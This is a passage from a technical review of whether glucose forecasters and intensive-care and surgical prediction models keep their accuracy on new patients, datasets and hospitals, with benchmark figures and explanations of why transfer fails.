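Newer benchmarks include many more people, but their main tests of generalization usually use new patients from the same data sets as the training patients. *GlucoBench* (Sergazinov, Chun and colleagues, 2024) contains five public data sets with 5 to 201 usable participants each. Its "out-of-distribution" test uses the 10% of people held out from each data set. The comparison test uses the last 16 hours of readings from people whose earlier readings were in training. The sensor, study and recruitment are the same in both tests, so both measure what this report calls same-dataset performance.

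In slides about the benchmark, Sergazinov reports that performance typically drops on held-out people, and that deep-learning models generally perform better on them than other models do. But the deep-learning models were not clearly more accurate on familiar people, where linear regression or ARIMA, a classical relative of the autoregressive model, had the lowest RMSE on three of the five data sets. Two of those three had only five and seven participants.

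MetaboNet-Bench, the benchmark of Jeffries and colleagues, has the same limitation on a larger scale, because people from each of its component data sets appear in both training and testing. It does include persistence, so the effect of testing on new people can be separated from differences in how hard people are to predict. At 30 minutes, the best model had an RMSE of 19.70 mg/dL on people whose earlier data it had trained on and 20.06 on new people. Persistence went from 25.94 to 26.42. The model removed 24% of persistence's error in both groups, so the new people were just a little harder to predict. Training on someone's earlier data gave no measurable advantage, although the researchers had not designed the models to exploit a known person's history.

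Simple models also achieve much of the improvement here. Ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, had an RMSE of 22.03 at 30 minutes, against 26.28 for persistence and 19.95 for the best model. With about a thousand parameters, it achieved two thirds of the best model's improvement over persistence. When glucose was very low, extending the last 15 minutes in a straight line beat every trained model at horizons of up to 30 minutes. *MetaboNet* cites a recent consensus that every glucose forecaster should be compared with persistence, linear extrapolation and a three-weight autoregressive model, so descendants of the universal model now serve as baselines.

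Both benchmarks contain a mild version of the smoothing problem. They fill short gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, so a filled-in value depends on a later reading. If an input window ends on a filled-in value, the input contains information about a future reading that a wearer's device wouldn't have yet. This probably affects few windows from 5-minute sensors, but it could matter for sensors that report less often.

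### CGM-LSM

CGM-LSM is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it predicts the next glucose reading instead of the next word. Given 24 hours of readings, it forecasts the next two hours. In *Let Curves Speak*, Luo, Kumbara and colleagues (2024) trained it on data from the American company WellDoc, covering 592 people, about half with type 1 diabetes and half with type 2. They then tested it on four people from OhioT1DM, a data set they had not used for training.

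| Test patients | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, type 1 | 9.36 | 15.64 | 26.30 |
| WellDoc, new patients, type 1 | 8.93 | 16.91 | 29.81 |
| WellDoc, new patients, type 2 | 7.77 | 13.88 | 23.49 |

The errors (RMSE in mg/dL) on OhioT1DM are about the same as on new type 1 patients from the source dataset, and lower at the two longer horizons. This is encouraging, but four people is a very small sample, and the researchers didn't train a version on OhioT1DM to show what local data could achieve.

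Luo and colleagues' claim to have halved the previous best one-hour error, from 31.97 to 15.64, is much less convincing. They compute the error over all the readings in the next hour, including those 5 and 10 minutes ahead, which are easy to predict. Glucose studies usually report the error only at the horizon, which here is minute 60. If the older figure was computed that way, the two aren't comparable. In MetaboNet-Bench, for example, persistence has an RMSE of 41.5 mg/dL at minute 60 but only about 28.5 over the whole hour, so changing the scoring alone would cut its error by almost a third.

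### Forecasters that never trained on the target

General-purpose time-series models are a harder test of transfer, because developers train them on series from many fields and researchers then apply them to glucose zero-shot. In *GlucoAgent*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models with persistence on nine public data sets, using 12 hours of glucose to forecast 30 minutes ahead. They also tested the GlucoAgent system, in which a language model (Claude Opus 5) writes and runs new analysis code for every forecast. The RMSEs, in mg/dL, include those of the best and worst general-purpose models.

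| Data set | Persistence | Timer | TimesFM-2.5 | GlucoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall2018 | 13.90 | 14.27 | 12.92 | 13.59 |
| BIG IDEAS Lab | 15.63 | 15.95 | 13.78 | 14.51 |
| ShanghaiT2DM | 15.03 | 15.40 | 11.14 | 11.13 |
| ShanghaiT1DM | 17.64 | 19.59 | 12.06 | 11.04 |
| HUPA-UCM | 21.58 | 24.49 | 17.35 | 16.35 |
| T1DM-UOM | 25.46 | 24.99 | 22.34 | 21.24 |
| Bris-T1D Open | 20.87 | 21.35 | 17.89 | 17.58 |
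| AZT1D | 22.34 | 23.17 | 19.69 | 20.07 |
| OhioT1DM | 24.16 | 25.46 | 20.88 | 20.76 |

Google's TimesFM-2.5 beat persistence on all nine data sets, by 7% to 32%, but Timer did worse than persistence on eight of them. A model can therefore produce plausible curves on a new data set and still be less accurate than repeating the last glucose reading.

Comparing TimesFM-2.5 with trained models gives an approximate transfer gap. Sun and colleagues report that on GlucoFM-Bench, the benchmark that supplied these nine data sets, TimesFM-2.5 came within 5% of the best recurrent neural network trained for the task. At the error levels in the table, 5% is about 1 mg/dL or less.

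*Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting* (2026) reports less favorable results for zero-shot models. At horizons of 30 minutes to 2 hours, they didn't consistently beat either a small transformer trained on the task or Elastic Net, another penalized linear regression. With 24 hours of history, small versions of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt had about 7% to 10% more error than these two baselines at 30 minutes in type 1 diabetes. TimesFM-2.5 was competitive but not systematically better. The two studies are compatible. At short horizons, a good zero-shot model roughly matches local training, as does a linear model that takes almost no effort to fit.

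### GluFormer's 19 cohorts

Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) report the widest transfer result in the field in *A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*, though it is not about forecasting the next half hour. They trained GluFormer to predict the next reading, using more than 10 million readings from 10,812 adults, most of them without diabetes. (Jeffries and colleagues test a different model called Gluformer.) They then applied GluFormer to 6,044 people in 19 outside cohorts, which covered five countries, eight sensors and conditions from obesity to type 1 diabetes.

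The model's representation, a list of numbers that summarizes a person's whole recording, is what transferred. These numbers predicted clinical measures better than standard CGM statistics or HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. In one group of 580 adults followed for a median of 11 years, 66% of new diabetes cases occurred in the quarter of people that GluFormer ranked as most at risk, and 7% in the quarter it ranked lowest. The 2024 preprint, *From Glucose Patterns to Health Outcomes*, also lists the generation of glucose curves as a separate evaluation from the 19 cohorts. The cohorts therefore provide strong evidence that a summary of glucose patterns carries over to other sensors and conditions, but almost none about whether GluFormer would warn a new wearer of low glucose 30 minutes ahead.

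Transferred representations can also lose their advantage when the final classifier is applied to a new cohort too. *GlucoPRISM* (2026) reports tests of classifiers trained to recognize diabetes or insulin resistance in one cohort and then applied to another. With a small version of GluFormer, the AUROC for diabetes was 0.72 when the classifier was trained on a Stanford cohort and tested on the Hall cohort, and 0.65 in the other direction. GlucoPRISM, which uses a different pretraining method, reached 0.77 and 0.76. Over 12 such tests, the small GluFormer's average AUPRC was 0.675, compared with 0.727 for GlucoPRISM and 0.699 for *GlucoFM* (2026), another model built for glucose.

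### Horizon, type of diabetes and extra inputs

Information about the individual helps more at longer forecast horizons. Sun and colleagues gave Chronos-2, a zero-shot model, either the last 12 hours of a person's glucose readings or everything recorded so far, typically five and a half days. They tested it on nine people from CGMacros, a data set with detailed meal logs. The longer history reduced the error by 6% at 30 minutes and by 18% at 2 hours. Nobody retrained the model, so the gain came entirely from the person's own past. A forecaster given only half an hour of readings lacks this history and, at long horizons, has to rely instead on what it learned from the patients it was trained on.

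The type of diabetes mainly changes how hard glucose is to predict. In GlucoBench, linear regression had an RMSE of about 12 to 14 mg/dL on the two type 1 data sets, and 5 to 7 on the two that mix people with type 2 and people without diabetes. A model that moves from type 1 to type 2 patients may therefore have a lower error after the move, whatever its transfer gap. TimesFM-2.5 improved on persistence about as much for type 2 as for type 1. Its error was 26% lower than that of persistence in ShanghaiT2DM, and 12% to 32% lower across the six type 1 data sets. Gani and colleagues tested transfer directly by training on one type and testing on the other, using filtered data.

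Age matters within type 1 diabetes. All the models in MetaboNet-Bench were markedly less accurate for people under 20. *Impact of Age Specialized Models for Hypoglycemia Classification* (2026) describes an earlier study that trained a separate model on each age group's data set and tested it on the others, predicting 30 and 60 minutes ahead. The model trained on DCLP5, a trial in children, transferred best, perhaps because children's more erratic glucose gives a model more varied examples to learn from.

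Insulin and meal records should help most at longer horizons, since they help explain changes that the sensor hasn't detected yet. In MetaboNet-Bench, adding both reduced the 30-minute RMSE by only 0.13 mg/dL for ridge regression and 0.71 mg/dL for the best model, and insulin was generally more useful than carbohydrates. GlucoAgent gained more from the meal logs, heart rates and activity records in CGMacros. These inputs cut its one-hour-ahead error after meals from 31.0 to 26.5 mg/dL, while Chronos-2 improved only from 31.9 to 31.1. GlucoAgent often looks up how the same person responded to similar meals, so it doesn't need to assume that the same amount of carbohydrate affects everyone alike.

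A model that learned such effects from its source patients does rely on this assumption, and it also relies on people keeping records in the same way. Jeffries and colleagues treat gaps of up to 12 hours between carbohydrate entries as time without food. In a group that logs carefully, that is mostly true. A forecaster trained on such a group will treat a missing entry as a missed meal, and will underestimate the glucose rise when someone in the target data set forgets to log lunch.

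## Do intensive-care and surgical predictors work at other hospitals?

Most intensive-care and surgical predictors still work at another hospital, but less well than a model trained there, and how much worse varies widely. Forecasts of vital signs a few minutes ahead work almost as well. Predictions of death and sepsis usually keep most of their ability to rank patients by risk, although one mortality model that did very well in Boston did no better than chance in Amsterdam. Predictions of when a patient will leave the ICU lose most of their ability to rank patients.

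### Circulatory failure, from Bern to Boston

*Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019) describes an early success, a warning system called circEWS built from 36,098 admissions in HiRID. Every 5 minutes, it estimates the risk that a patient's circulation will fail within the next 8 hours. A patient has circulatory failure if their lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is at least 2 mmol/L and they either have a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg or less or are receiving drugs to support the circulation.

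On HiRID, the full model, which uses 112 variables, had an AUROC of 0.940, and a compact version with 17 variables had an AUROC of 0.939. MIMIC-III also contains those 17 variables, so Hyland and colleagues tested the compact version there, both with and without retraining. Without retraining, it did only slightly worse than on HiRID. Retraining improved it only slightly, and made it worse at thresholds that catch nearly every event.

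The gap may be small partly because the local model had less data to learn from. MIMIC-III supplied 2.8 million training examples, compared with HiRID's 13 million, and its blood-pressure readings are much further apart in time. More detailed records from Boston might have produced a better local model and therefore a larger gap.

The choice of outcome also helps transfer, because both hospitals measure lactate and blood pressure and record the drugs, so one rule can label the patients in both. The model also receives these quantities as inputs. On HiRID, a simple decision tree using only their latest values had an AUROC of 0.883. Much of the task is therefore to recognize how close a patient already is to the threshold, which should work about as well in Boston as in Bern.

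When the full system was set to catch 90% of events on HiRID, about 30% of its alarms were correct. It raised roughly one false alarm per patient per day, or about 60 a day when Bern's 60-bed unit was full. Precision would probably be lower in Boston, where 1.8% of the time points preceded a failure, compared with 3.1% in Bern. Even if the model separated patients equally well in both places, a precision of 30% at Bern's rate would fall to about 20% at Boston's. Hyland and colleagues adjusted for this difference in rates before comparing the two.

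### Sepsis across four databases

Sepsis has no simple definition. In *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (2021), Moor, Bennet and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each of MIMIC-III, eICU, HiRID and AmsterdamUMCdb, which together supplied about 136,000 ICU stays. Every hour, each network predicts whether sepsis will begin within the next 6 hours. The average AUROC was 0.847 on held-out patients from the same database and 0.761 on patients from a database the models had not trained on.

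The second figure comes from combining models. For each target database, Moor and colleagues ran the networks trained on each of the other three and used the highest risk estimate at each hour. This matched or beat the best single network on every target, so the average loss for a network trained on one database is probably at least 0.086.

Sepsis models lose more practical value at a new hospital than the drop in AUROC suggests. Moor and colleagues adjusted all their tests to a sepsis rate of 17%. At that rate, with the threshold set to catch 80% of cases, local models and models trained elsewhere would both catch about 14 of the 17 cases in 100 ICU stays. The local model would raise about 21 false alarms and give a median of 3.7 hours' warning, compared with about 33 false alarms and 1.75 hours for the models trained elsewhere. Although Moor and colleagues call the fall in precision, from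 39% to 29%, minor, staff would have to respond to over 50% more false alarms, with less than half as much time to act on the real ones.

Results at a real hospital could be worse. In eICU and AmsterdamUMCdb, only 8% of stays included sepsis. If models trained elsewhere had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate there, about 15% of their alarms would be correct. The evaluation also counts at most one alarm per stay, but a system in use could raise several. Finding the threshold that catches 80% of cases requires outcomes from the target patients, which a hospital won't have collected for a newly installed model.

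Some of the loss may come from the labels. Like Rockenschaub and colleagues, Moor and colleagues identified suspected infections in HiRID and eICU from antibiotics alone. They compared this substitute with the original rule on the other two databases. In MIMIC-III, 69% of the patients flagged by at least one rule were flagged by both. In AmsterdamUMCdb, the figure was 42%, because most patients there had had surgery and surgical patients often receive antibiotics as a precaution. Among the non-surgical patients, it was 78%. A network trained on HiRID and tested on AmsterdamUMCdb is therefore trained with one definition of sepsis and tested with another, while the network trained on AmsterdamUMCdb is tested there with the same definition.

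### Two commercial models

Hospitals had already widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary model from an American maker of hospital record software, when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an external validation of it in hospitalized patients. Moor and colleagues describe its performance in that validation as surprisingly poor. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, add that both its ranking of patients and its predicted risks were poor, which could endanger patients. Without a locally trained model for comparison, these results don't establish a transfer gap, but they show why a developer's own figures are not enough to justify installing a model.

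de Hond and colleagues had a local model to compare with when they tested another commercial product, Pacmed Critical. It estimates the risk that a patient will die or return to the ICU within 7 days of leaving it, to help doctors decide when a patient is ready to go. Its AUROC was 0.78 at the Amsterdam hospital where its developers trained it and 0.72 at a university hospital in Leiden. A version retrained on Leiden patients from 2011 to 2015 had an AUROC of 0.79 on the same test patients, those from 2018 and 2019, so the transfer gap was about 0.07.

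That is a substantial loss between two hospitals in the same country whose patients had similar ages and rates of readmission and death. But the hospitals used different record systems, and the Leiden version included some extra variables on severity and medical specialty, so those variables may explain part of the gap. The original model's predicted risks were also poorly calibrated in Leiden until the researchers corrected them with local data.

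### Death and discharge from one source

In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026), Pardo, Gómez and colleagues in Tarragona, Spain, transferred two neural networks from MIMIC-IV to three target datasets. Both networks were trained on stays of at least 48 hours and use the same 16 inputs. One predicts death in the ICU, and the other predicts discharge within the next 48 hours. On MIMIC-IV, newly trained versions had AUROCs of 0.933 for death and 0.727 for discharge.

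The table compares the original models, applied without retraining, with local models trained from scratch on each target. The last column gives the original model's AUROC gain over chance (0.5) as a share of the local model's gain.

| Outcome and target | Trained on target | Trained on MIMIC-IV | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, eICU | 0.950 | 0.834 | 74% |
| Death, HiRID | 0.971 | 0.868 | 78% |
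| Death, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.963 | 0.489 | none |
| Discharge, eICU | 0.716 | 0.552 | 24% |
| Discharge, HiRID | 0.759 | 0.570 | 27% |
| Discharge, AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.823 | 0.651 | 47% |

Pardo and colleagues attribute the discharge model's poor transfer to differences in how hospitals are organized. When a patient leaves depends not only on recovery but also on free beds, local policy and whether the hospital has a step-down ward. A model trained in Boston can learn local discharge patterns, many of which don't apply in Bern.

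The Amsterdam result for death is much stranger. Low blood pressure, poor oxygenation and unconsciousness are dangerous everywhere, so a model that uses them should do better than chance. Pardo and colleagues cite an earlier mortality model, by Lim and colleagues, whose AUROC was about 0.87 on AmsterdamUMCdb without any local training. Pardo and colleagues checked that each input had the same meaning and units in all the databases, and they conclude that the collapse reflects a real distribution shift that retraining can correct. But retraining would also correct for a mistake in how the data were coded, so the recovery doesn't rule out such a mistake.

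Scaling is another possible cause. The borrowed model scaled its inputs with constants from MIMIC-IV, while every retrained version used constants from the target. When Pardo and colleagues froze the layer that detects patterns over time and retrained only the final layers, using Amsterdam's scaling, the AUROC rose to 0.926, so the frozen layer evidently still extracted useful information. They did not test the unchanged model with Amsterdam's scaling, which would have shown how much of the collapse came from the constants alone.

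The very high local scores for predicting death also call for some caution. The model uses the last 48 hours of each stay, so it compares the hours before death with the hours before survivors left, which are about as easy to tell apart as possible. Moving the window back by 24 hours gave the locally adapted models AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91, and moving it back by 72 hours gave AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.79. Pardo and colleagues didn't test the borrowed model at these earlier times, when a warning would be more useful.

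The local scores for death in the table are also medians over several training runs, because some runs failed. The worst local model had an AUROC of 0.773 on eICU and 0.714 on HiRID, both lower than the scores of the model borrowed from Boston. A hospital that trained its own model only once could have ended up with a worse model than the borrowed one.

### Six transfers among three American databases

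In *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) attempted a more demanding prediction of death. They used data from the first 72 hours in the ICU to predict whether sepsis patients still alive at that point would die later in their hospital stay. Their cohorts have 15,415 stays from MIMIC-III, 32,837 from MIMIC-IV and 24,562 from eICU, with death rates between 12% and 13%. They tested transfer between every pair of datasets in both directions, with and without fine-tuning on the target, and scored the results by AUROC.

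| Source and target | Trained on target | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.857 |
| MIMIC-III to eICU | 0.862 | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV to eICU | 0.862 | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| eICU to MIMIC-III | 0.886 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| eICU to MIMIC-IV | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.872 |

The zero-shot models scored between 0.018 and 0.045 below the local model and kept about 90% of its advantage over chance. Fine-tuning recovered between a quarter and three quarters of the loss. For predicting death, however, Pardo and colleagues found that on every target their fine-tuned models slightly outscored the typical model trained from scratch.

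Both studies transferred a mortality model from MIMIC-IV to eICU, with similar AUROCs of 0.834 and 0.844. The transfer gaps were 0.116 and 0.018, and they differ almost entirely because the local models performed differently. In the last 48 hours of a stay, a local model may exploit signs of what staff have already decided, such as how they withdraw drugs or reduce monitoring, and these habits differ between hospitals. Neither study tests this explanation, but the two gaps are too different for a single number to describe how well models transfer between MIMIC-IV and eICU.

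### Vital signs during surgery

In the operating room, the task is closer to glucose forecasting. In *VitalBench*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 30 minutes of records to forecast vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 minutes. Their data cover 962 operations at a hospital in Seoul (VitalDB) and 3,221 at a hospital in Irvine, California (MOVER-SIS). The table gives the RMSE of MambaTS, the most accurate of the six models they transferred, when trained on each data set.

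| Horizon | MOVER-SIS, own | MOVER-SIS, from VitalDB | VitalDB, own | VitalDB, from MOVER-SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| 3 min | 0.089 | 0.094 | 0.067 | 0.070 |
| 10 min | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 30 min | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.095 |

Cai and colleagues say the errors are in each variable's original units, but they are too small to be in beats per minute or mmHg, so the variables were presumably rescaled. The ratios between errors are still informative. The model from Seoul had 5% to 7% more error in Irvine than the local model, and the model from Irvine had 2% to 5% more error in Seoul than the local model there.

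At a 1-minute horizon, the two gaps are the same in relative terms. At longer horizons, the gap grows for models trained in Seoul and tested in Irvine, and shrinks in the other direction. Cai and colleagues think this is probably because VitalDB, the Seoul dataset, has less than a third as many operations to learn from. Training on only 962 of the Irvine operations would test this directly. The explanation is plausible, but the hospitals also differ in other ways. Seoul's drug records cover two intravenous anesthetics, while Irvine's include inhaled ones and a long list of injected drugs.

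The small gaps also depend on the model. iTransformer, another neural network, had an average absolute error of 0.052 on MOVER-SIS when trained there and 0.063 when trained on VitalDB, a rise of 21%. For MambaTS the rise was 6%. The two models performed almost equally well when trained and tested on the same dataset, so those scores were of little use for predicting which would transfer better.

### Why some transfers lose more than others

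The distance between hospitals is a poor guide to how well a model transfers. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues trained on 146 of eICU's hospitals and tested on the other 62. The average AUROC was 0.859, compared with 0.862 when patients from the same hospitals appeared in both training and testing. Moving to a new hospital within eICU therefore made almost no difference, while moving to eICU from either MIMIC database lowered AUROC by about 0.02. On MIMIC-IV, the model trained on eICU did slightly better than the one trained on MIMIC-III, although both MIMIC databases come from the same Boston hospital.

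The hospitals in eICU share a data format, a list of variables and a way of identifying sepsis patients, but separate databases do not. Liang and colleagues selected eICU patients by admission diagnosis and MIMIC-IV patients by antibiotics and cultures, so the two groups of "sepsis patients" are somewhat different. Much of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore come from how researchers assembled the data. The loss in performance from Amsterdam to Leiden fits this explanation, because the two hospitals are similar but kept their records in different systems.

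Differences in the records also help explain why results for transfer in one direction don't predict results in the other. In Liang and colleagues' results, the AUROC gap between the transferred and local models is 0.045 from eICU to MIMIC-III, about twice the 0.023 gap in the reverse direction. MIMIC-III has nursing notes for 94% of the 4-hour steps into which they divide each stay, while eICU has none. A local MIMIC-III model that used no notes had an AUROC of 0.857, so about 0.029 of the 0.045 gap reflects notes that the eICU model could not learn from, and only 0.016 reflects everything else. In the reverse direction, the local eICU model has no notes either, so it is easier to match.

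A model trained without a variable can't benefit from it when the target dataset includes it, while a model trained with the variable needs a placeholder when the target lacks it. HiRID lacked 5 of the 16 inputs that Pardo and colleagues needed, so they filled them with constants such as the MIMIC-IV average. The mortality model still kept 78% of the local model's advantage, probably because the missing inputs, including one rarely used drug, mattered less than blood pressure and consciousness.

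Datasets can also differ in their mix of patients. In the cohorts of Moor and colleagues, 80% of the Amsterdam patients were surgical and 15% medical, while in eICU 19% were surgical and 79% medical. But eICU is so large that it still includes over 10,000 surgical stays, whereas the Amsterdam data include only about 2,400 medical ones. All else equal, a model trained on eICU should therefore transfer better to Amsterdam than a model trained in Amsterdam would to eICU.

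### Forecasting a measurement or predicting an event

A 6% increase in RMSE and a 0.08 fall in AUROC are not on the same scale, so the studies don't support an exact ranking of tasks. Still, vital-sign forecasting has clear advantages for transfer. The outcome is a later reading of the same quantity, it needs no local definition, and the latest reading already contains most of the information needed to forecast a few minutes ahead. As in glucose forecasting, this last advantage can make a model look more skillful than it is. VitalBench includes no persistence baseline, so it is unclear how much better the models transferred between Seoul and Irvine did than repeating the last value.

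How far ahead a model predicts probably affects transfer more than whether it predicts a number or an event. Li and colleagues' eICU model predicted whether vital signs would cross a threshold over the next 6 to 24 hours, and on MIMIC-IV it lost most of its advantage over simply using the last measured value as the prediction. circEWS, which predicts an event up to 8 hours ahead, transferred well. Its outcome is defined by a rule about measurements. Sepsis is also defined by a rule, but that rule depends on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, and discharge is entirely a staff decision. There is less reason to expect a model from another hospital to predict an outcome when that outcome depends more on what staff choose to do.

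Results for predicting death range from a loss of 0.018 to complete failure, even though death needs no labeling rule. The timing of death in an ICU can depend on decisions to limit treatment, and Pardo and colleagues could exclude patients with such decisions only where the database recorded them. But the model that failed in Amsterdam lost only about 0.1 on HiRID and eICU, so differences in end-of-life care are unlikely to explain the whole failure.

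Forecasts are also much easier to check at a new hospital. A hospital that adopts a model for predicting blood pressure 10 minutes ahead can compare its forecasts with thousands of actual readings on the first day. With a sepsis model, staff may need months to collect enough cases, and they first have to agree on which patients had sepsis.

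## What makes a predictor fail on new patient data?

A predictor can fail on new data because the patients are different or because the new hospital measures, treats or labels similar patients differently. Changes over time and differences between sensors can also cause failure. A low score doesn't show which of these is responsible, and researchers who look for the cause may find only part of it.

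### A readmission network in Düsseldorf

In *Evaluating a Recurrent Neural Network Model for Predicting Readmission to Cardiovascular ICUs*, Moazemi, Kalkhoff and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 11,513 patients from the cardiovascular units in MIMIC-III. When a patient is about to leave intensive care, the network estimates the risk that they will return within 48 hours. Its inputs are ten vital signs and laboratory values at hourly steps, plus age, weight and length of stay. One version used data from the whole stay, and another used only the last 48 hours.

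On held-out Boston patients, the two versions had AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.80. On 502 patients at the university hospital in Düsseldorf, their AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.55, which are hard to distinguish from chance with only 100 readmissions. The 48-hour version identified 58% of the readmitted patients in Boston and 6% in Düsseldorf. Readmission in Düsseldorf may simply be hard to predict from these inputs, but nobody trained a version on patients there to test this.

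Some of the same researchers later compared MIMIC-III with COPRA, the Düsseldorf hospital's own records, to find out why the network had failed (Kessler, Dewitz and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Generalizing Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*). The average Düsseldorf patient was older (67 years against 62), heavier (80 kg against 68) and taller (160 cm against 139). An average height of 139 cm is implausible for adults, so part of this difference must come from how the data were recorded. If 18% of the MIMIC-III entries had a zero in place of a missing value, a true average of 170 cm would appear as 139 cm, and 83 kg as 68 kg.

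They also compared vital signs with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series in time until they line up as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. After they removed short and mostly empty series, the median distance for temperature was 7.4 between a Düsseldorf and a Boston patient, 5.9 between two Düsseldorf patients and 4.0 between two Boston patients. Oxygen levels showed the same pattern by a small margin. For heart rate and blood pressure, two Düsseldorf patients typically differed more from each other than from a Boston patient.

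Kessler and colleagues also suspect differences in clinical practice, measurement technique and hospital infrastructure, and the 2022 paper suggests different rules for care and discharge, but neither study measured any of these. The comparison covers 30,284 MIMIC-III records and 5,524 from Düsseldorf, many more than the patients used to train and test the network, so the differences it found may not be the ones that affected the network's performance.

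### Values outside the training range

Researchers usually standardize each input before feeding it to a neural network:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the input's mean and standard deviation. In a strict zero-shot test, both come from the source. *Missingness-Aware Prior-Data Fitted Network for Irregular Clinical Time-Series* (2026), for example, estimates them on MIMIC-III training patients and keeps them fixed for eICU.

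Fixed normalization constants keep a value's meaning the same in both data sets, but they don't correct mismatched units. American hospitals report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in mg/dL, while many European ones use µmol/L, which gives numbers 88.4 times as large. Suppose the source mean is 1.4 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 1.5. A normal value of 1.0 mg/dL becomes −0.27, but the same value in µmol/L, 88.4, becomes 58. No training patient had a value near that, so the model's output is arbitrary.

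Scaling each hospital's data by its own mean, as Moazemi and colleagues appear to have done, prevents such extremes but removes real differences between hospitals. A patient who weighs 80 kg is average in Düsseldorf and 12 kg above average in MIMIC-III, so the same person produces different inputs. If a hospital's patients had worse kidney function overall, this scaling would make it look normal.

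Even when the units are correct, the new data can contain values that were rare in the training data. In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe SafeICU, a data set from an eight-bed children's ICU in New Delhi. They sorted vital-sign readings into bins derived from the training data, then trained models to fill in hidden readings. In figures that appear to be for heart rate, the model trained on children filled in 87% of adults' readings correctly, the same share as a model trained on adults. The adult model filled in 74% of children's readings correctly, compared with 79% for the model trained on children.

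A likely reason is that heart rates from birth to age 18 cover most of the adult range, while adults rarely have the rates that are normal in infants. Devadiga and colleagues don't test this explanation.

This kind of failure is often easy to spot because many values in the target dataset lie at or beyond the edge of the source dataset's range, and predictions bunch together or become absurd.

### When staff order tests

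Sicker patients get more tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that, among 10,000 patients who received anesthesia, those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients. The timing of a test is also informative, because hospitals routinely draw blood in the early morning to have results ready for doctors' rounds, and a test at another hour often means that somebody is worried about the patient. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of a test order can predict death better than the test's result.

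A model can learn a hospital's testing habits as well as its patients' physiology. In *Domain Generalization under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) predicted death in eICU from which measurements were recorded each hour, without using their values. The predictions were well above chance, but they became markedly worse when the researchers trained on some US regions and tested on another.

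Comparing hospitals can't isolate the effect of which readings are recorded, because patients and treatments differ too. Kim and colleagues tested this effect in a controlled experiment with smartphone motion data, using a network that recognizes activities such as walking. They kept 20% of the readings in every recording and changed only which ones. Accuracy fell from 80% to 54% when more readings were kept from some channels than from others. They then gave each activity its own sampling pattern in 90% of training recordings. The network was right 94% of the time when the pattern matched the activity, and 43% of the time when it matched a different activity.

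In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic sepsis model at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. Hospitals retrain this version on their own patients. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a test that doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The patients in that second analysis probably had sepsis more often, since AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so some of the fall in AUROC may come from the change in who was included.

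Hiding the testing schedule from a model did not improve transfer in the one direct test here. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, trained networks on MIMIC-III patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order fewer tests for patients who go on to do well. They compared each network's C-index, a measure similar to AUROC but for survival times, with that of a network trained on an equal number of weekend patients. The two scores differed by 0.016 for a network without schedule information and by 0.011 for one with it. Each difference has a standard deviation of about 0.01, so the results don't favor either approach, although Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the schedule harms transfer.

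Hospitals differ in how often they take measurements, as well as in why they take them. In many hospitals in poorer countries, nurses chart vital signs by hand every hour or so, while public data sets often come from continuous monitors. Devadiga and colleagues trained a model to predict shock in SafeICU patients from data at 5-minute intervals, then applied it without retraining to data at intervals of 10 to 60 minutes. AUROC was 0.87 at 5 minutes and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 at the longer intervals.

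This is encouraging, but the coarse data are medians of readings recorded every 15 seconds. Each hourly value summarizes up to 240 readings, so it is much steadier than a single reading written down by a nurse. The simulated measurement times also don't reflect how concerned anyone was about the patient. The test covers only coarser data, and real hourly charts would probably be harder to predict from.

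### The same readings under different treatment

A forecast depends on what staff do next. Suppose that 60% of patients with a certain pattern of falling blood pressure will collapse if untreated, and 20% if they receive a drug in time. The risk a model learns is an average over the treatments $t$ that its source hospital gives to such patients:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, t).$$

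If the source hospital treats 80% of these patients, their average risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. At a hospital that treats 30% of them, it is 48%. A model trained at the source hospital would therefore underestimate the risk at the second by 20 percentage points, even though the patients and the drug are the same. This error is dangerous because staff at the second hospital are less likely to treat these patients.

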